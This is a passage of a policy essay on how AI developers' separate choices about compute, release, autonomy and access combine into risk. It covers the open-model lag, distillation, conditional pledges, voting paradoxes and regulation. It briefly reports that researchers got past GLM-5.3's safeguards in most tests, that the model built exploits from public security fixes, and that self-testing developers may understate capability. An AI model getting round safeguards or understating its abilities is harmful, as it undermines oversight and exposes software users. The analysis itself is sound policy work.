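If a disaster requires a highly capable model, wide release and a lot of autonomy, mixed profiles are reassuring only if what one developer supplies can't be combined with what another supplies. In that case, the developer with the most capable model restricts who can use it, the developers that publish weights have weaker models, and nobody supplies all three. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, a single developer took all five harmful steps only about once in 2,000 cases.

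Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide how much it does without approval, so wide release already allows autonomy. Such models lack only the capability of the restricted ones, so the safety of a mixed profile depends largely on how soon an open-weight model can do what a more cautious developer has kept restricted.

### How far behind open models are

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of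 simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

GLM-5.3 may not have been as good as Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months before August, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But it was good enough to be dangerous, and Anthropic's restrictions didn't apply to it.

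Several groups have measured the lag between closed and open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the release of a model's weights to the first public closed model with the same score. Epoch AI averages the gap on its index of general capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability, including in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks, in human working time, that each kind of model can handle.

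| Ability | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General capability, best US open model at release | 175 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
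| Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI, December 2026 |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three of AISI's simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The five months in the table is the time between the two releases.

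Most of these figures may understate the true lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

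A shortage of computing power doesn't hold open models back for long. xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, scored 147 on the Epoch AI index. About six months later, in January 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download and which scored 148. It took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 86 times less than the speculative estimate for Grok 4.

Running the models is cheap too. One attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. At advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

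### Training on a rival's answers

One reason open models catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can also distill a model without permission and without its weights, using only the answers from a hosted service. A company that has never published its models' weights can therefore contribute to an open model that someone else publishes.

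In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such campaigns, as Lawfare recounts. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, which accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

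By September, Anthropic had described five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, more than previously reported, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The same month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies, including Z.ai, in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and made development much faster and cheaper.

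These accusations come from competitors and a rival government, and the counts measure how much data the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. There is better evidence from when the supply of data shrank. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early signs that new defences had cut the data collected by about 90–99%. Z.ai then missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of such defences, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.ai did depend on the data, although it still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

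Wide hosted access to one developer's model can also offset limits on another's computing power, through distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut US restrictions on chip sales, because a company short of chips can build on abilities that a rival has already paid to develop.

The copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warned in February. It may also lack abilities that the original withholds. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind on general capability when its weights came out. But on a simulated 32-step attack it reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's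 answers about general subjects and programming. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on hacking slowed the spread of that ability, but not for long, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's tests later the same year.

### Methods, staff and stolen weights

Ideas also move between companies through publications and people who change jobs, such as Sutskever, who left OpenAI for Safe Superintelligence. Nobody can count these transfers the way Anthropic counts exchanges with Claude, so it's hard to say how much they matter.

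The weights of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons at length before answering, came out 130 days after the first public closed model with the same score, so the new reasoning methods took about four months to reach an open model. DeepSeek may have worked them out itself or learned from others' published work, but the US agencies say it also used distillation to train R1.

The lag figures already include all of these routes, because they compare finished models however their developers made them. How much each route contributes matters mainly for policy. Blocking distillation doesn't affect staff who change jobs, but restrictions on chips affect every route that ends in a training run, because a developer that learns a method still needs the hardware to use it.

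Theft of weights is the exception, because a stolen model needs no further training and the thief gets its full capability immediately. Even Anthropic isn't sure that it could stop a determined government from stealing Mythos 5. Thieves may not share the model, so theft would probably give it to one government or group rather than to everybody. Still, a developer with poor security may be less cautious about release than its policy suggests.

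### Promises that depend on rivals

One developer's choices can also change another's rules. When Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause, some cited what competitors might do, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the promises concerned development itself. They therefore covered training compute and capability targets.

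Other clauses cover safeguards, which affect release and access tiers. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework let it require weaker safeguards in a field if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also had to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a similar exception, on the grounds that lowering its safeguards in that case would add little risk.

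Promises that lapse when a rival takes the same risk can turn a cautious developer into one that is permissive on several dimensions. Suppose developer X promises to stop training at a danger threshold unless a rival has already passed it, and to offer hacking help only to vetted users unless a rival offers it to everyone. Y passes the threshold but restricts its model carefully. Z publishes the weights of a smaller model that is good at hacking. Y's training frees X from the first promise, and Z's release frees it from the second. X can then train past the threshold and drop the vetting, a combination that neither Y nor Z chose.

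If every developer matched the most permissive setting on each dimension, profiles would no longer be mixed. In the example with five harmful steps and unrelated errors, the chance that a single developer takes all five would rise from 0.05% to 6.5%, which is the chance that all five happen, whether through one developer or several.

These clauses make sense for a single step, because one more source of a dangerous ability adds little if everyone already has access to it. But the rival's model may be somewhat weaker than the one released in response, so each exception can allow a little more than was available before, and the next developer can then point to the new level. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival doesn't prevent this, because a weak safeguard would meet the requirement if the rival had none.

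A clause permits a company to relax but doesn't require it to. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Conditions can also encourage caution, since a company may be more willing to stop if it knows that its rivals will stop too. The companies' calls for a shared pause haven't yet produced that assurance. Such a pause would require several well-resourced companies, in countries including the US and China, to stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that no company has committed to going first, and that the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

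### How caution spreads

Caution can also spread from one company to another. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, like Anthropic's Glasswing, gives defenders early access to models. The two programmes may be independent responses to the same danger, but each makes it easier for the next company to justify holding a model back.

A leading developer also has some control over how fast capability spreads to companies that depend on its models, even those with no interest in being cautious. If Z.ai needs outputs from US models, tighter access to those models delays Z.ai's next open release, whatever Z.ai thinks about the risk.

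Slowing open models has drawbacks. Open models let people keep their data private and do safety research that requires the weights, as AISI acknowledges, and defenders can use them to find flaws. Mistral told Axios that independently examined open models are a check on a handful of companies that would otherwise decide what is safe for everyone. The longer open models lag behind the best closed ones, the longer those companies have exclusive control of the best models.

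### How long the lag needs to be

A lag protects people only if it gives defenders enough time to prepare. The time they need depends on the danger.

| What the time is for | Time needed | Compared with recent lags |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one software flaw and shipping a fix | About 10 weeks, in the model by Landolt and colleagues | Slightly longer than the shortest lag, 64 days |
| The best head start with two flaws | 24 weeks, in the same model | Within the 4–7 months measured for hacking |
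| Extra safety work before building AGI | A year or two, which Shulman thinks most leaders would want | Longer than any of the measured lags |

For hacking, a lag of about six months might be enough to make mixed profiles protective, and recent lags have been close to that. The six-month figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a simple model with estimated success rates.

It also assumes that defenders can keep up as models improve. If defenders need seven months to prepare for each new level of ability, and open models reach that level after five, software is exposed for two months each time. If new levels arrive every two months or faster, the exposure never ends.

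Faster updates would help as much as a longer lag. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases in a row, in under two days each, but Firefox sends out updates only weekly. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed. A head start lets defenders find flaws before attackers do, but publishing a fix can show attackers where to look.

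Some dangers have no quick fix. A software company can send an update to millions of users in a week, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop and distribute. If open models became able to help design such a pathogen, a six-month lag would mostly postpone the danger. Mixed profiles would protect people only if the lag lasted for years or developers kept that ability out of open models altogether.

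The lag may soon grow. A US rule that took effect in November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects this to become a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. The interval matters because an ability that closed models gain too late for one open release won't be openly available until the next. If each release lags by 64 days and releases are six months apart, abilities take two to eight months to become openly available, with an average of about five. If releases were a year apart, the average would be about eight months, unless another company published a comparable model first.

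Other evidence suggests a shorter lag. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla made that estimate before the chip rule took effect and before Anthropic reported its new defences against distillation.

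## Group decisions and limits when the choice is a package

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't stop a developer from going too far. The remedies for the unilateralist's curse are meant to prevent this by having actors share what they know, raise their threshold for acting, or defer to the group. Bostrom and colleagues developed these remedies for a single step, and some carry over to several dimensions better than others.

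### Raising the threshold on each dimension

Raising the threshold carries over best. A developer that can't consult its rivals should take a step only if its estimate is above a threshold, which rises with the number of developers that could take the same step. If there are several steps and their values simply add up, each developer should apply the rule to each step separately. Developer i takes step j only if

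x_ij > T(n_j)

where x_ij is its estimate of the step's value, n_j is the number of developers able to take the step, and T is the threshold for that number.

This rule applies to each step separately, regardless of a developer's overall record. A developer that is more cautious than its rivals on compute, capability, autonomy and access must still discount its judgment on release if it is the most eager to release, because its own error then determines the outcome. In the earlier example with five harmful steps and unrelated errors, most of the developers that made a mistake could have cited their caution on the other four steps as a reason not to adjust.

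Suppose four developers face five steps worth −1 each, and their errors are unrelated. With thresholds of zero, at least one step happens 97% of the time. With the recommended threshold of 1, this falls to 37%. But if all five steps were worth +1, the group would miss at least one of them 28% of the time with a threshold of 1, compared with almost never with a threshold of zero.

The threshold can also differ between dimensions. If only two companies can afford the largest training run but four have a model worth publishing, the threshold is 0.54 for training and 1 for publication. A developer that estimates the value of each step at 0.8 should train the model and keep the weights private.

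Caution elsewhere can sometimes justify a smaller discount. If a developer's errors on different steps are correlated, its pessimism about four steps makes its enthusiasm for the fifth more credible. With a correlation of 0.5, a developer whose estimates for four steps are each one standard deviation too low has an expected error of −0.8 standard deviations on the fifth, instead of zero. But the developer would have to know that its four low estimates were too low rather than correct.

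The rule is harder to apply when steps interact. Publishing a model's weights might be harmless today but become dangerous once someone else publishes good software for running autonomous agents. So the developer has to estimate the value of its step given what others have done and are likely to do.

### A separate vote on each step

Majority voting works well when the steps don't interact. If five developers voted on each of five harmful steps and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one step passed would be about 15%, compared with 98.7% when any developer can act alone. Voting also works for matters of degree. If each developer prefers settings closer to its own favourite, a majority will settle on the median. If each developer aims for the right level, as in the earlier example, the medians are right on average, unlike the combined maximum.

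Suppose three developers are voting on whether to train a larger model, release it widely and grant it more autonomy. Developer A thinks a powerful model is safe for everyone to use as long as people approve its actions. B would let a powerful model act alone, but only for a few vetted users. C would give everyone an autonomous model, but only a weak one. All three think giving everyone a powerful, autonomous model would be a disaster.

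| Developer | Larger training run | Wide release | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

The group approves all three steps, which is the package that every member ranks last.

If the vote only permits the steps, each developer can still stop at the two it wanted. The package becomes dangerous if the three are running a joint project, or if a less careful company uses every permission. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that actors who can't hold a vote should go ahead if and only if they judge that a majority would be in favour. In this example, that norm does worse than no norm. A correctly predicts that B and C would approve more autonomy, so it grants autonomy as well as taking the two steps it wanted. B and C reason the same way about the steps they oppose, so all three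 developers take all three steps, which none of them would have done alone.

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied votes in which the winning combination is the one that the fewest people voted for. An earlier version by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker contains the same pattern of votes as the table. Each of three voters chooses Democrats for two of three offices, and each picks a different pair, so Democrats win all three although nobody voted for that result. Milder cases have happened in practice. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both. In 1990 voters in Los Angeles County approved two environmental bonds and rejected a third, but fewer than 6% chose that combination, while 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three.

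A combination that nobody voted for isn't necessarily bad. Brams and colleagues show that voting on each part separately amounts to scoring every package against every ballot, adding one point for each part that matches and subtracting one for each part that differs. In the example, doing all three steps scores 3 and each pair scores 1. If the steps were independent, doing all three would be a sensible compromise, because each developer would get its way on two of three questions. But the developers could cast the same ballots if doing all three were disastrous, so the ballots can't show whether the package is a good compromise.

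Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that when voters' wishes on one issue depend on the result of another, majority rule can choose an outcome that every voter ranks last.

Voting on each issue separately can disappoint most voters even when the issues are independent. Suppose five developers vote on three steps. Two favour all three steps, and each of the others favours only one, a different one each time. Every step passes 3–2, but three of the five developers opposed two of the three steps. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes this problem, known as Anscombe's paradox after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. It can't occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the vote across the issues, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023).

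Large majorities don't prevent the disastrous package, though. With five developers and five steps, each developer might oppose a different step and fear all five together, yet every step would pass 4–1. Adding developers and steps in the same way makes the majorities as large as we like, so the problem can be ruled out only by requiring unanimity. That would give the most pessimistic developer a veto.

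The outcome also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among those able to take the step, but point out that this can exclude actors who never developed the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. With several dimensions, the voters could change from one vote to the next. If C has never built the data centres for a larger training run, it has no vote on that step, which then passes 2–0.

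### Voting on whole packages

The developers could avoid the disaster by voting on packages. Suppose they prefer any pair of steps to a single step or none, and rank the main packages as follows.

| Package | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Training and autonomy | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Release and autonomy | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| All three | Last | Last | Last |

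All three together now loses 3–0 to any pair. But the group can't choose among the pairs, because training plus release beats training plus autonomy, which beats release plus autonomy, which beats training plus release, each by 2–1. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with developers rather than dimensions as the voters.

Brams and colleagues discuss a probable real case of a majority cycle from 1846, when the US House of Representatives was considering money for a territorial settlement with Mexico. An amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, would have banned slavery in any land acquired. In the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction, a majority preferred the money with the ban to the money without it, a larger majority preferred the money without the ban to no action, and another majority preferred no action to the money with the ban. Only the first of these contests matches a vote the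 House actually held, so the cycle depends partly on Riker's reading of members' preferences.

The developers could also use approval voting, in which each one backs every package it finds acceptable. If each approved of its favourite pair and of doing nothing, doing nothing would win with three votes. The result depends on how readily each developer accepts a package.

Package votes also quickly become unmanageable. The six levels of release and five levels of autonomy described earlier make 30 combinations, without counting compute, capability or access. Xia, Lang and Ying argue in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* that asking voters to rank every combination is impractical beyond about three issues. If voters name only their favourite, each combination may get a single vote.

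### Voting on one step at a time

The group could instead vote on the steps in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. Suppose each developer in the example votes for whatever keeps their best remaining package possible. If the first vote is on training, it passes. Release passes next, because A and C prefer it to autonomy once the larger training run has been approved. Everyone then votes against autonomy, since it would complete the disastrous package.

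Lacy and Niou found that sequential voting always avoids an outcome that everyone ranks last. The result is still arbitrary, however, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the package. Voting first on training leads to training and release, voting first on release leads to release and autonomy, and voting first on autonomy leads to training and autonomy. A developer that looks ahead may also vote against a step it wants. For example, B favours a larger training run, but if it helps to defeat that step, it gets its second choice instead of its third.

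The protection also weakens as the number of issues grows, because only the last vote takes place with all the other issues settled. Xia and colleagues give an example with three issues in which sequential voting picks an outcome that everyone ranks below four of the other seven possible outcomes. They show that the method is much safer if voters' wishes on each issue depend only on issues already decided.

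Training comes before release, but a developer may support a larger training run only if access to the model will be restricted. Its vote on training then depends on a later vote on access. The group could vote on connected issues like these together, as small packages.

Sharing information may work better than any of these votes. Suppose each developer values its first, second and third choices among the pairs of steps at 3, 2 and 1, and all three steps together at −10. The average value is then 2 for each pair and −10 for all three. Ranking packages by average value can't produce a cycle, and the developers can break a tie by drawing lots. This also works with several dimensions if developers can put honest, comparable numbers on packages, which would be hard for competitors.

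### When one dimension decides for the group

Developers might find it easier to rank packages on one dimension at a time and then combine the rankings. In *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, the philosopher Christian List (2002) studied groups that do this. His example is a group that ranks industrial policies separately by economic growth, employment and ecological sustainability.

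List assumes that, on each dimension, all members see the options along the same line from left to right and prefer those closer to their own favourite. With only one dimension, majority voting would then produce a consistent ranking. With several, List proved that any rule meeting conditions much like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant, meaning that whenever all members prefer one option to another on that dimension, the group has to prefer it overall.

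Suppose release is the dominant dimension and every developer prefers package P's release policy to package Q's. The group must then rank P above Q, even if every developer thinks P grants a disastrous amount of autonomy.

A fixed order of priority is defensible if the group agrees on it, but List notes that people often disagree more about which issue matters most than about the options on each issue. The group can also avoid the theorem by deciding each dimension separately, but List points out that this isn't possible when the decisions come in packages, which is where the separate votes of A, B and C went wrong.

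### Limits on a single dimension

Governments can impose limits without waiting for developers to agree. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

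The presumption identifies large training runs well enough, but it is little help in determining which developer is most permissive. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that 33 models exceeded the compute threshold, and couldn't rule out another 22. All seven developers with a compute estimate in the earlier comparison had exceeded it, including Mistral and Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was below the threshold, although it matched Grok 4 on general capability. The Commission can respond to such cases by changing the threshold or adding benchmarks without a full vote of the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

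On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the United States restricted a different dimension, access tiers. Its order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

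Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to separate its customers by nationality, so a limit on one group of users became a complete withdrawal. But the order still allowed Anthropic to train new models, keep selling older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, and let its American staff keep using the two it had disabled.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the order did little to reduce what users could do, because they could switch to a rival. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and it had seen only part of the government's evidence.

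The order also shows the curse in reverse. One government's decision cut off customers around the world, so if several governments can each block a model, the most worried of them may determine whether it is available anywhere. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt almost all new releases by leading developers.

### What developers can do instead

A limit on one dimension leaves a developer free to go further on another.

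| Dimension with a limit | What a developer could do instead |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Use more compute for each answer, build agent software around a smaller model, or train on a larger model's answers |
| Capability target | Aim higher in fields that the limit doesn't cover |
| Release breadth | Rely more on hosted products or on use inside the company |
| Autonomy for customers | Grant more autonomy inside the company |
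| Access tiers | Offer older models, or products that provide part of the restricted capability |

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models had a similar effect within one company, because other models took up most of the freed chips.

The alternatives to training compute are the best documented. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold, a revoked US reporting rule set at 10^26 FLOP, and the UK's emerging code all leave out inference, the computing a model does when it runs. He suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer, which would put the second model well below the EU threshold.

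Regulators could measure training and inference compute together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much inference compute. The measure is an approximation, and someone has to choose the weights.

Another approach is to limit several quantities at once. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. Two others would ban runs above 10^27 and cap the speed of computing clusters, one at 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^27 would take more than three years, so the speed cap would restrict developers well before the cap on total compute did.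 But all these thresholds limit compute, so a developer could stay within every one of them while publishing its weights or letting its agents run unsupervised.

Rules on inference would cover more of the gap. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. The ratings apply to models on commercial services, not to copies that people run on their own machines.

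### Rules that link dimensions

Some rules make the limit on one dimension depend on the setting on another. The end of the June order was closer to this kind of rule. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic regained wide access by accepting more oversight, and the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

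Companies' own frameworks link access to measured capability, as with Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. Such rules limit the dangerous combination of high capability and wide access without restricting weaker models. But they depend on accurate tests, and a developer that tests its own models has a reason to find them less capable, since a lower result allows a wider release.

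A linked rule would also solve the problem facing A, B and C. They could agree that no developer may take all three steps, but each may take any two. Every member would vote for this rule because each ranks the full package last, and the group would never need to choose among the pairs. But the rule wouldn't help if one developer's choices could add to another's. A and B could still build powerful models while C released a weak autonomous one to everybody, and C might then train its next model on A's answers.

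In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, the economist Andreas Kleiner (2026) works out when a linked limit is better than separate ones. In his model, a principal, such as a regulator, sets the rules for an agent, such as a developer. The agent knows more about the right action on each dimension but prefers to go further than the principal would like.

Suppose a developer's preferred settings for release and autonomy are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20. The regulator always wants both settings 5 lower than the developer does, but it can't see the developer's preferences. If the regulator limits each dimension separately, the developer is so biased that the best policy is to fix both settings at 10. If the regulator instead caps the total at 20, the developer can go further on one dimension only by holding back on the other.

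If a developer prefers 19 for release and 13 for autonomy, the regulator's ideal is 14 and 8. Under the cap on the total, the developer chooses 13 and 7, each 1 away from the regulator's ideal. Under the separate limits, its choices are off by 4 and 2. If the regulator's loss is the sum of the squared errors, the loss is 2 under the cap on the total and 20 under the separate limits. Over all possible preferences, the cap on the total halves the average loss, from 16.7 to 8.3. With five dimensions and a cap of 50, it would cut the average loss by four-fifths.

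The cap on the total works because the developer is equally biased on both dimensions. Although the regulator learns little from the developer's wish for more of everything, how the developer divides a limited total reflects what it knows. Kleiner shows that if the biases differ, the cap should give more weight to the dimension with the larger bias. When the bias is small compared with the regulator's uncertainty, a simple cap on the total is not the best rule, and the ideal rate for trading one dimension against the other varies from point to point.

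The example depends on strong assumptions. There is one developer, whose bias never changes, and the regulator knows the size of that bias. The regulator can observe the settings and commit to its rule, but it can't use fines or payments. Release and autonomy are measured on numerical scales. In practice, EU law allows fines, release and autonomy have no such scales, and outsiders can rarely observe autonomy inside a company.

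The most important assumption for AI is that losses on the two dimensions add up. A total of 20 would then let a developer choose 20 for release and 0 for autonomy, or the reverse, and neither choice would count as especially dangerous. But if publishing the weights of a very capable model could cause a disaster by itself, restraint elsewhere would not make up for it. A regulator would then need a firm limit on publishing such weights, and could let developers trade one dimension against another only within that limit.
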